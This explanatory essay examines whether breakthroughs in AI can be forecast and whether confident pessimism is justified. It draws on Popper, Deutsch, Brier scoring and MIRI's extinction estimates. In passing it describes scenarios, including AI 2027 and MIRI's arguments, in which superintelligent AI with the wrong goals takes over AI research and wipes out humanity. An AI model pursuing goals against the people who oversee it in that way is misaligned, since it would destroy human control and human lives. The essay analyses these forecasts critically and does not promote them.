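# Whether Early Breakthroughs in a Technology Can Be Forecast, and Whether Confident Pessimism About AI Is Justified

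## What confident pessimism about AI is, and how confidence in a forecast is measured

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what a technology will do, when, and with what consequences. Many of the most disputed forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are both negative and confident. Some people are sure that AI will not reach a certain ability for decades, while others are sure that it will, and that it will then kill everyone. Some in both groups also believe that nobody can foresee the discoveries a young technology will bring, and it isn't obvious that this belief is consistent with their confidence.

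Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012) that the computer scientists he talked to generally didn't predict that any specific, difficult technology would arrive soon. They agreed with him that the future is very hard to predict, but then immediately told him that some such technology was more than 50 years away. He objected that a lower bound on an arrival date is itself a strong prediction. Someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is should widen the range of plausible dates in both directions. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini does roughly this in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, language models could do most economically useful mental work better than human experts. He also wouldn't be surprised if, after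 five years, they had improved only in ordinary ways.

The other version of the puzzle concerns catastrophe. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, but that "we know" it is lethally dangerous. They argue that some forecasts are easy and others are hard. The physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have known that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

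Neither pair of beliefs is strictly contradictory. A person who spreads their expectations over everything from 60 to 600 years is very unsure of the date but can consistently say "not within 50". The beliefs conflict when the confident forecast depends on the very thing the person professes not to know. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, nobody can rule out that it is fairly easy. A mathematician may have no idea what geometers will discover next century and still be sure that none of them will square the circle with compass and straightedge, because this has been proved impossible. A forecaster who is confident despite such ignorance likewise needs something that plays the role of the proof.

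### Two forecasts about discoveries

Capability pessimism is the forecast that AI will not gain some ability, or not for a long time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have put tens of millions of cleaning robots into homes, has published such forecasts, with dates, since 2018. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expects that no robot before 2048 will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and that none before 2050 will understand human beings the way a six-year-old does.

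Outcome pessimism is the forecast that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe, such as human extinction. The clearest numerical example is MIRI's *The Problem*, which puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond soon and aggressively. Because this figure is conditional, a reader who expects governments to act could accept it and still think extinction less likely than not.

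Both are forecasts about discoveries. In his 2025 list, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will remain unsafe near people unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems. He expects computing with new kinds of artificial neuron to have several candidates by 2036 but no clear winner. In each case, he is predicting that a missing invention won't appear, or won't mature, by a given year.

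MIRI's forecast depends on two predictions, that discoveries in AI capability will come and that discoveries in alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, will come too late. MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. It could easily see alignment taking several generations of researchers, and thinks it extremely unlikely that the world has that long. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent extinction, and its About page now says the problem is "not on track" to be solved by the time AI companies build something smarter than people.

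Outcome pessimism of this kind is a claim about the order of two discoveries, and an order can be much easier to predict than a date. If one job will take between 5 and 20 years and another between 40 and 100, we know which will finish first even though we can't name the year either will finish. That is the best reason to think Yudkowsky and Soares can be confident of the result without knowing the timing. But it works only if alignment really is that much slower, and "alignment will take generations" is a claim about how hard an unsolved problem is, which is the kind of claim Muehlhauser objected to his computer scientists making about AI itself.

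In MIRI's argument, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at everything) with the wrong goals causes extinction. Being more than 90% confident in that outcome requires being more than 90% confident in every step of the argument, including the claim that alignment won't be solved in time.

### Credences and where they start

A credence is the strength of a person's belief in a claim, written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an academic who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will still be alive at his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. MIRI has published something close to a credence. Brooks gives none for his "no earlier than 2048", so a reader can't tell whether he is 70% or 99% confident. Much capability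 pessimism is stated this way.

It is usually sensible to start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. If it has rained on three of the last ten comparable days, a forecaster with nothing else to go on should say 30%. But it can be hard to decide which cases are comparable. As the philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the same event can fall under several descriptions, and its probability can change with the description. A robot as clever as a dog could be classed with the inventions that roboticists have awaited for decades, or with the abilities that AI systems have lacked at some point, many of which they have since acquired. The two classes suggest quite different dates. MIRI counts overreliance on analogies among the common errors about AI, since a machine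 with humanlike intelligence is, in its view, something new. That may be right, but a forecaster who rejects every reference class gives up the most ordinary check on a credence and has to rely entirely on the argument for it.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated person calls many events 60% likely, about 60% of them happen. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, gave an early example of checking calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), using 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is within the range they gave. When they put it at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts were informative, since rain became more frequent as the stated probabilities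 rose, but the highest probabilities were far too high.

Calibration alone is a low bar. Someone who says "30%" every morning in a town where it rains three days in ten is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Brier wanted a single score that would reward telling the days apart and would also give forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. For one yes/no forecast, the Brier score is

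(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses this version, which runs from 0 to 1. Brier's own formula adds the squared gap for "it won't happen" as well, so his figures for yes/no questions are exactly twice as large.

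| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%. The 90% forecast scores better by 0.15 if the event happens and worse by 0.45 if it doesn't. It therefore takes three successes to offset one failure, so 90% is the better forecast only if the true chance is above 75%. With a true chance of q, the 90% forecast scores 0.81 − 0.80q on average and the 60% forecast scores 0.36 − 0.20q, and the two are equal at q = 0.75.

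More generally, the average score for stating p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecast can reduce it. The second part is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants a good score should state their real credence. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the actual forecasts scored just under 0.10.

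The Brier score barely distinguishes between degrees of near-certainty, which is a weakness when judging very confident forecasts. If one person gives a breakthrough a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998. The University of Virginia Library tutorial describes an alternative, the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The same two forecasts then score 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score therefore seems more informative for judging people who are inclined to say "never".

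Scoring a forecast requires agreement on the outcome, which is a problem for both kinds of pessimism. Brooks keeps a category for cases where something resembling the predicted event has come early but isn't, in his view, what its promoters promised, such as driverless taxis that get help from remote staff. A critic might record such a case as 1, meaning the event happened, where Brooks would record 0. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to record it, so the only outcome anyone could ever record is 0. A 90% forecast of extinction can therefore receive a penalty of 0.81 if extinction doesn't happen, but nobody could record the 0.01 penalty it would receive if extinction did happen.

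Partly for this reason, people interested in long-range questions often look at a forecaster's record on other questions. A superforecaster is someone with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. Such a record is evidence of calibration on similar questions, but how far it carries over to discoveries in AI is uncertain.

### Excessive confidence and overconfidence

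In ordinary speech, someone is overconfident about a forecast if they are surer of it than their evidence allows. A person can be overconfident about a single forecast, even one that turns out to be right. Psychologists use the word for a pattern across many answers or many people. Don Moore and Paul Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence in the research. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five quiz answers right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

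Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that bears most directly on forecasts. In a typical experiment, people answer a question such as how long the Nile is by giving a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. If they were calibrated, nine in ten of these ranges would contain it, but in the studies that Moore and Healy review, fewer than half did. Soll, Palley and colleagues describe a similar gap in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, with 90% ranges that contain the answer as little as half the time. Someone who is 90% sure that a technology will arrive between 2070 and 2120 is also giving a 90% range, and people are probably not much better calibrated about dates decades away than about the lengths of rivers, though this is an inference. Muehlhauser recommends calibration training, in which people write down predictions with probabilities and check them later,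 but he knew of no study showing that practice on short-term questions improves long-term forecasts.

One wrong forecast doesn't establish overconfidence in the psychologists' sense. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% confidence has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and that AI systems did so in July of that year. The Brier score for that forecast is about 0.95, close to the worst possible. But even for calibrated forecasters, about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen, and nobody can tell from this question alone whether it was one of those expected misses.

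With a longer record, bad luck can quickly become an implausible explanation for misses. If someone makes 20 independent forecasts at 90% confidence, and they are well calibrated, they would miss ten or more less than once in 100,000 tries. But forecasts about related technologies may not be independent. Those about robot hands, robot carers and delivery robots may all succeed or fail together, depending on whether one or two inventions arrive, so 20 such results can provide little more evidence than two or three.

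Muehlhauser ran into this distinction when his essay accused the computer scientists of overconfidence. A reader asked how he could say so without counting the pessimistic predictions that had turned out true, and he withdrew the charge because he didn't know how their other forecasts had fared. He still argued that it is incoherent to claim to know little about the future while setting strong lower bounds on when a technology will arrive. This complaint is about the scientists' credence and their reasons for it, not how sure they sounded or how readily new evidence would have changed their minds. A critic can test it without waiting 50 years by asking what they knew about the difficulty of the problem that justified ruling out the early dates.

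## Whether future knowledge can be predicted at all

The best-known argument that nobody can foresee discoveries comes from Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science. He published it in 1957 in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against Marxism and other doctrines whose followers claim to have found laws of history and to read the future from them. Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes it at length. The core is short:

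1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of human history.

Popper concluded that there can be no science of history that forecasts revolutions the way astronomers forecast eclipses.

People disagree about whether anyone can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper thought no one could, and his short defence was close to a truism: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Few people dispute, however, that knowledge shapes history. Popper thought that even someone who regards ideas as by-products of economic conditions has to admit it.

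The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who had attended Popper's lectures as a student (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*), illustrated the idea with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are talking about the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then stops when he realizes he has just invented it. A full prediction of a really new concept has to contain the concept, so it can't come before the discovery.

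But the Stone Age forecaster could instead have predicted that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move a heavy load than dragging it. He wouldn't have had to invent anything, and his listener could have checked the forecast just as well. Much of the disagreement over Popper is about how many useful forecasts are like that one.

### The proof that Popper credited to Turing

Popper didn't regard his short defence as a logical proof. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he wrote in the same preface that he also had a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published the proof in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, where he credited the technique to a personal communication from the mathematician Alan Turing in about 1950.

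Popper's argument, in outline, is that a calculating machine can't predict its own future results, even if it knows its exact present state and the laws that govern its workings. If someone asks it at noon what result it will have reached by one o'clock, it has to trace everything it will do in that hour. But it will spend the hour on this very calculation, so it has to describe each step as well as carry it out, and it can't finish describing the last step before taking it. It therefore gets its answer at one o'clock or later, too late to be a prediction. A faster machine has the same problem, because it has its own faster steps to describe. Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of predictors that exchange results, and so to a whole society of scientists.

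A bigger machine might still predict a smaller one from outside, but nobody is outside the civilisation whose future knowledge they want to predict. To work out exactly what physicists will discover next, an observer would need to know most of what physicists know, and an observer who succeeded would have made the discovery first.

Scientific American describes a different argument for a similar limit, by the physicist David Wolpert. He argues against the possibility of Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that can calculate the future because it knows every law of physics and the position of every particle. The demon would be wrong whether it answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you give an answer other than 'yes' to this question?" Wolpert's proof assumes almost nothing about physics or the demon's computing power, only that the demon is part of the universe it is predicting.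 Takacs similarly argues that even an agent whose every move is determined can't predict its own future states.

These results are correct, but they concern a very demanding kind of prediction. Reviewing *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith accepted as reasonable Popper's point that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. But a forecaster can give an event a 70% chance without claiming certainty, and can expect better batteries by 2035 without fully describing their own future state of mind. Syrakos (2024) goes further in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, arguing that one well-known paradox of this kind shows only that you can't predict something while acting to make your own prediction false.

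Some real forecasts do have that feature. A warning of catastrophe makes itself false if it persuades governments to prevent the catastrophe. MIRI's extinction estimate allows for this because it is conditional on what governments do.

Popper left room for conditional predictions. He wrote that his argument was compatible with testing an economic theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Some of his admirers take a stricter view. Brett Hall, a podcaster who popularises Popper's ideas, claimed that all predictions involving people are prophecies, meaning claims to knowledge that nobody could have. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, replied that people predict each other all the time. He expected his landlord to be upset if he stopped paying rent. He also expected Hall either to rebut his post or to change his mind publicly, and Hall posted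 a response four hours later. Masrani could also cite Popper's list of things that social reformers can't do, such as introduce agricultural tariffs and lower the cost of living at the same time. Several items on the list are debatable, but Popper plainly thought that social scientists could make predictions of this form.

### The content of a discovery, its date and its effects

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues against the claim that nobody can predict future knowledge. If "future knowledge" means things that nobody knows yet, it is true by definition that nobody knows them now, but it doesn't follow that nobody can correctly predict what people will come to accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers on an exam, because it is impossible to know the answer to a question you don't know the answer to.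 The professor is right about the impossibility, but he hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions.

That is a good objection to calling the argument a logical proof, but it is less helpful to forecasters. The past is full of knowledge that no one anticipated, as the same article acknowledges, and it would be odd to expect this to stop. Popper's premise is therefore better understood as a strong generalisation from experience, which can have exceptions, combined with a logical point about the content of new ideas.

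In many cases, people can predict an advance without knowing the ideas behind it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in using evidence to do good, one participant told Muendel, a follower of Popper, that he could foresee more energy-efficient computer chips although he didn't understand current ones. Muendel agreed, as long as progress continues, but pointed out that society might turn against growth and stop making better chips. This is true, but it is an ordinary reason for doubt, of the kind that applies to a harvest forecast, and is unrelated to the impossibility of knowing future ideas in advance.

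Sometimes people can even say roughly when they will learn something. Before the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating, physicists expected that within some years it would either find the Higgs boson or rule out the simplest theory that required one, though they didn't know which. They could forecast an answer because they already had the question, the method and a machine designed to settle it. Nobody in 1900 could have made this forecast, because the question didn't exist yet.

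The effects of a discovery can be harder to predict than its arrival. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines someone in 1900 trying to forecast future energy production. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity, and no one knew it could produce power, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear energy. If someone had magically told the forecaster about nuclear power, the forecaster might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and so prevent global warming. That would also have been wrong, partly because an environmental movement opposed nuclear power. The effects of a discovery depend on whether people adopt it, and their reasons for adopting or rejecting it may also be new ideas.

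Szilard was in a much better position in 1939 than Deutsch's forecaster. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus a few months earlier, so he only had to foresee what other people could do with that discovery, and the possibility of a bomb followed from physics he already knew. Popper's argument is much weaker against forecasts of this kind, where the central idea exists and the remaining work is to develop it, than against forecasts that depend on an idea nobody has had. But forecasters often disagree about which situation they are in, and in AI they disagree about it constantly.

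### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who did founding work on quantum computing, has built Popper's argument into a general rule about forecasts. He defines a prediction as a conclusion drawn from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to alter without spoiling its account of the facts and whose known rivals have failed under criticism. A prophecy is a claim to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has created yet. By these definitions, an astronomer who says that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 is predicting, while someone who says that computers will have made lawyers obsolete by then is prophesying, however good their reasons sound.

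He also holds that nobody can get round this by predicting probabilities instead. Zender's *The Unknowable Future* quotes his claim that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will make the difference. This is stronger than anything in the proof that Popper credited to Turing. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. When Walker asked whether we should use such numbers to decide which risks to work on, Deutsch answered, "Basically, absolutely not." He made an exception for probabilities that come from a good explanation, such as the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years.

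This exception is also a conditional prediction. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will be on course to hit the Earth, but whether it hits also depends on whether people deflect it, and so on what they learn about deflecting asteroids during the next thousand years. The calculated figure is the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes.

Deutsch acknowledges the general difficulty, using Mars as an example. Even the planet's orbit depends on future knowledge, because people might one day learn how to move it and decide to do so. He still thinks it reasonable to predict the orbit, because the human condition would have to change extremely before anyone could move Mars. That seems right, but it is a judgement about how far human knowledge will reach and how soon, which his rule seems to forbid. If he can say that moving Mars is a long way off, then some forecasts about future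 knowledge are legitimate, and critics have to examine the reasons for each one.

His choice of successful forecasts supports the same conclusion. He praises a book from around 1970, *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, in which the dissident Andrei Amalrik argued that it would not. Amalrik was out by only a few years, and Deutsch admires him for explaining why the system couldn't last. Yet this was a forecast about a society of nearly 250 million people, any of whom might have had an idea that saved it. Deutsch partly answers this by arguing that in a society that suppresses new ideas, people can predict that life will go on as before until something destroys the society, whereas the future of an open society that survives is opaque. Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, similarly expect the study of the past to become a less effective guide to the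 future. Deutsch's argument helps to explain why a Soviet collapse might be easier to forecast than the future of Silicon Valley, but it also makes predictability a matter of degree.

Walker also challenged Deutsch over a passage in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which seems to promise that people will conquer ageing within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had said people would solve the problem within a certain number of years, it was a prophecy and he shouldn't have written it. He could defend the claim that nothing in known biology sets a fixed limit on the human lifespan. This distinction is useful for technology forecasts, because it is often easy to establish that no known law prevents a technology, but doing so gives almost no information about when it will arrive.

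Deutsch is right that nobody can calculate the probability of an unimagined discovery as they can calculate the probability of an asteroid's approach. But a credence doesn't need to come from such a calculation. Deutsch rejects credences too, since he thinks that the growth of knowledge has nothing to do with raising or lowering degrees of belief. Whether forecasters should state credences is a separate, practical question, but the claim that these probabilities can't be known can be tested. If it were true in every sense that matters, forecasters who gave probabilities for discoveries would do no better, over many questions, than people who guessed. Only the record of forecasts can show whether they do better.

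In a talk to Oxford transhumanists, which *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* quotes, Deutsch said that attempts to extract unknowable answers from existing knowledge will be biased towards bad outcomes. The idea is that we can see today's problems but not tomorrow's solutions. A commenter in the same discussion, on the forum LessWrong, asked how anyone could know the direction of the bias if the truth is unknowable. Deutsch could reply that we know these forecasts leave out every future solution. But they leave out new dangers too. A forecaster in 1900 who couldn't foresee nuclear power couldn't foresee nuclear war either. Without some estimate of whether the new solutions or the new dangers will matter more, nobody can tell which way the omissions bias the forecast.

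### Foreseeing who wins without foreseeing the moves

A common reply to Deutsch uses chess to show that you can be nearly certain of a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. As the same commenter put it in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, you can't predict the moves of a good chess program, because if you could, you would play at least as well as it does, but you still know that it will beat you.

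Chess shows that one version of the Popperian argument is logically invalid. We can't conclude that an outcome is unknowable just because we can't know what ideas people will have.

Popperians have answered that a chess program doesn't create knowledge. It searches through moves that the rules already allow, so an observer who predicts its victory hasn't predicted any new knowledge. But the example works just as well with a human grandmaster, who does come up with new ideas and whose victory over a beginner is about as predictable. Some Popperians accept this and say that people can predict small amounts of new knowledge in narrow fields, as a novelist can predict that she will finish a book before she has worked out the whole plot. That is sensible, but they have then given up the claim that predicting new knowledge is impossible. The argument is now about how much new knowledge a forecast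 involves and how wide the field is.

On that narrower question the Popperians have a better case, and it helps to look at where the confidence in chess comes from. Chess organisations rate players on their past results. Under the usual formula, a player with a rating advantage of *d* points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. An advantage of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and one of 400 points about 0.91. A forecaster can use this without understanding a single move because thousands of earlier games stand behind the ratings, the rules don't change, and there are only three possible results. Take away those supports and the forecast gets much weaker. If the players could change the rules halfway through, or if neither had ever played anyone, knowing that one of them was cleverer would still tell you something, but not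 that the expected score was 0.91.

People who expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity often compare it to a much stronger chess player, whose win we can predict without predicting the moves. This answers the complaint that they can't describe how the defeat would happen. But they have to argue separately that the AI's advantage would be large, that it would matter in the world as it does on a chessboard, and that the AI would oppose us. Whether the outcome is an "easy call" depends on those arguments.

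### AI 2027 and its Popperian critics

Popperians have used these ideas to criticise current forecasts about AI. A frequent target is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes, often month by month, how AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people around the end of that year. In one of its two endings, they then wipe out humanity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, called it a "scary and vivid manifesto" in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* and noted that even Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read it.

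Popperians object that the scenario depends on a long series of discoveries that nobody can know in advance, and that graphs and equations don't turn a prophecy into a prediction. On this view, conceding that the dates might be wrong doesn't help, because it still assumes that the discoveries will come. Masrani makes a similar complaint about longtermism, the view that influencing the very distant future is a key moral priority. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had told him that forecasting AI differs from forecasting the climate only in degree. Masrani answered that climate scientists rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas AI forecasters rely on trends, which come to an end.

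Masrani is right that nothing guarantees a trend will continue, but Daniel has a point too. We can use physics to calculate how much the Earth will warm if people emit a given amount of carbon dioxide, but not how much they will emit, which depends on the price of solar panels, on batteries and on inventions that nobody has made. A forecast of the actual temperature in 2100 therefore contains a forecast about technology, as Deutsch's story about nuclear power shows. Masrani's contrast holds only for the conditional predictions of climate science. How far we can trust a trend in technology depends on the evidence for that particular trend.

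The objection is stronger against the detailed story in *AI 2027* than against its forecast of the direction and speed of progress. *AI 2027* names a few of the technical breakthroughs that its fictional company makes, such as a way for an AI to reason in a form richer than text, but researchers had already published these ideas. MacIntyre's argument explains why the scenario could hardly include any others. If more capable AI in fact depends on an idea that nobody had in 2025, the month-by-month story is almost certainly wrong in detail. A commenter on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, another LessWrong post, made much the same point but thought the scenario might be right about the direction and speed of progress. The commenter added that the forecast relies heavily on measurements by the evaluator METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. To refute the forecast, a critic has to show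 that those measurements are a poor guide, because forecasters can extend a trend without knowing which ideas will keep it going.

*AI 2027* does rather well by one Popperian standard. Masrani accepts a forecast about people only if it concerns specific events, under specific conditions, within a specific time, so that anyone can check it afterwards. He rejects, for example, the forecast that a technological "singularity" will arrive at some unstated date. *AI 2027* is far easier to refute than that because it gives months for its events. But a forecast can be easy to refute and still be unlikely to come true, like a prediction of next week's lottery numbers.

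A bigger problem for the critics is that several of them make forecasts themselves. *AGI isn't close*, a Popperian essay, dismisses the common fears about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the full range of human abilities) as "prophecy", but its title is itself a forecast about when people will discover something. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) follows Deutsch in holding that AGI will first require a breakthrough in philosophy, because nobody yet understands how people create explanations. Deutsch compares hoping to build AGI without this understanding to hoping that a skyscraper will fly if you make it tall enough.

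That may be a good explanation of why some methods fail. If so, it supports the prediction that these methods won't produce AGI unless somebody adds a new idea. It doesn't support "not soon" unless the new idea is also far away. A Popperian has no special way of knowing that, because a forecast that no important idea is coming is also a forecast about future knowledge. The physicist Albert Michelson made a similar mistake in 1894, when he declared that the most important laws of physics had all been discovered and that the chance of anything supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. It also isn't clear that the understanding has to come first. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, and engineers built programs that write fluent prose before anyone could explain how people do it.

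The same goes for the claim that nobody will solve alignment in time. In a passage that New York Moves reprinted, Deutsch gives the example of a condemned prisoner who has won a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The prisoner might persuade the king to repeal the law, or learn a conjuring trick, or escape, and the possibilities are infinite. If what saves him is a new idea, he can't know it today, so he shouldn't plan as if it will never exist.

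This is excellent advice for the prisoner but a weak reason to expect him to survive. Deutsch notes that only one of the possibilities has to work, but even an endless list of possibilities can have a small total probability. If the best plan has a 1% chance of working, the next 0.5%, the next 0.25% and so on, the prisoner's total chance of escape is below 2%. Not knowing which idea will save him is consistent with his being almost certainly doomed, and also with his being fairly safe. So someone who cites Popper against the pessimists about alignment can't then cite him for the view that researchers will solve it.

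### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Popper's argument does limit confident negative forecasts in one way. Suppose a researcher has studied every known approach to alignment and is 95% sure that none of them will work in time. To be at least 90% sure that nobody will solve the problem in time, the researcher must also be about 95% sure that no other approach will succeed if the known ones fail (0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947). If the researcher is only 80% sure of that, their overall confidence falls to 76%. Nobody can check an approach that doesn't exist yet for flaws, as the researcher can by reading papers on the known ones, and a forecaster who has found fault with every proposal so far may easily forget that one not yet proposed could work.

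A roboticist who expects no dexterous robot hand for decades needs to do the same calculation, as does a philosopher who has shown that no current AI design could create explanations.

Some evidence can still bear on the unlisted ideas. An impossibility proof, like the one for squaring the circle, would show that none of them can work, and a short deadline would leave little time for them to appear. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids part of the problem by making its central claim conditional on techniques and understanding like today's, which Popper would have had to accept as a form of prediction. But the reader then needs a separate reason to believe that understanding won't improve enough before somebody builds the machine. There is no impossibility proof for alignment or for AGI, and the length of the deadline is disputed, so that reason has to come mostly from how often and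 how quickly new ideas have appeared in comparable fields.

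## Which things about a young technology can be forecast

The rate at which new ideas arrive matters less if a technology can be built without them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs an insight, a new idea the problem can't be solved without. People forecast grind fairly well. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take, as long as they aren't working on it themselves. Announced release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of design, art and programming.

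Insight is much harder to forecast. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was proved only in November 2026, with AI. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved, even though they knew exactly what they had to prove. People forecasting AI didn't even know which insights were missing, as Armstrong and Sotala point out.

But not every forecast based on incremental work is credible. Someone who predicts human-level AI for the year computers become as fast as a brain assumes that only hardware is missing. Armstrong and Sotala often found no argument for this assumption in the predictions they collected. They thought one of the few convincing arguments that incremental work alone would be enough was for whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer.

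It can also be hard to tell in advance which kind of problem you have. In the comments on *Overconfident Pessimism*, one reader guessed that nuclear fusion might need only incremental work, but added that the line between the categories may be especially fuzzy before anyone has the details. Another cited the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. People began to talk seriously about classifying them all once Daniel Gorenstein had a specific plan. A plan whose steps people can list is probably the best sign that most of the remaining work is incremental.

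### Adding up many steps

Suppose a technology needs k steps, one after another, and the steps arrive independently at an average rate of r a year. Each step takes 1/r years on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1/r years as well. The averages add up to k/r. For independent waits the squares of the standard deviations also add up, to k/r², so the standard deviation of the whole wait is

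√k / r

The uncertainty grows more slowly than the wait because some steps come early and others late, and these errors partly cancel. The table compares a technology that needs one rare insight with one that needs 25 more frequent steps.

| | One insight | 25 small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per year (r) | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Average wait | 20 years | 20 years |
| Standard deviation | 20 years | 4 years |
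| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 39% | 0.1% |
| Chance of still waiting after 30 years | 22% | 1% |

A forecast of "about 20 years" is useful for the 25 small steps but of very little use for the single insight. People can also see that 15 of the 25 steps have already happened, but they can't see the insight getting closer. Someone who knows the insight's rate and has already waited ten years should still expect to wait another 20, on average, so a technology that depends on it can look 20 years away until the day it arrives.

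The total time that many small steps will take is predictable only if the forecaster knows how many are needed (k) and how fast they arrive (r), and early on nobody does. If steps arrive at 1.25 a year and the technology might need anywhere from 5 to 50 of them, the average wait could be anywhere from 4 to 40 years. If every number of steps in that range is equally likely, the forecast is 22 years, with a standard deviation of 11 years. Almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from not knowing k, and the rest comes from the irregular timing of the steps.

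The rate r is also uncertain. A forecaster who has seen n steps can estimate it with a typical relative error of about 1/√n, which is 50% after four steps and 20% after 25. A young technology can therefore be hard to forecast even if everything it still needs is routine.

The model is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If 24 of the 25 steps are routine and the last is the rare insight, the average wait becomes 39 years, give or take 20. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from that one step, so a forecast that only incremental work remains needs an argument that no such insight is missing. If any one of four different insights would be enough, the average wait falls to five years, give or take five. Armstrong and Sotala mention this possibility but say a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming it.

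Steps may not be independent either. If they all need the same funding or the same chips, a shortage delays them all, so the errors no longer cancel.

Rates can also change as a field develops. If each of the 25 steps makes later ones arrive 5% faster, the average wait falls from 20 years to about 12. If each step makes later ones take 5% longer, because researchers solve the easy problems first, the average wait rises to about 38 years. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research assume the first case, and many who expect a slowdown assume the second. In the first few years, it is almost impossible to tell the two cases apart by counting steps.

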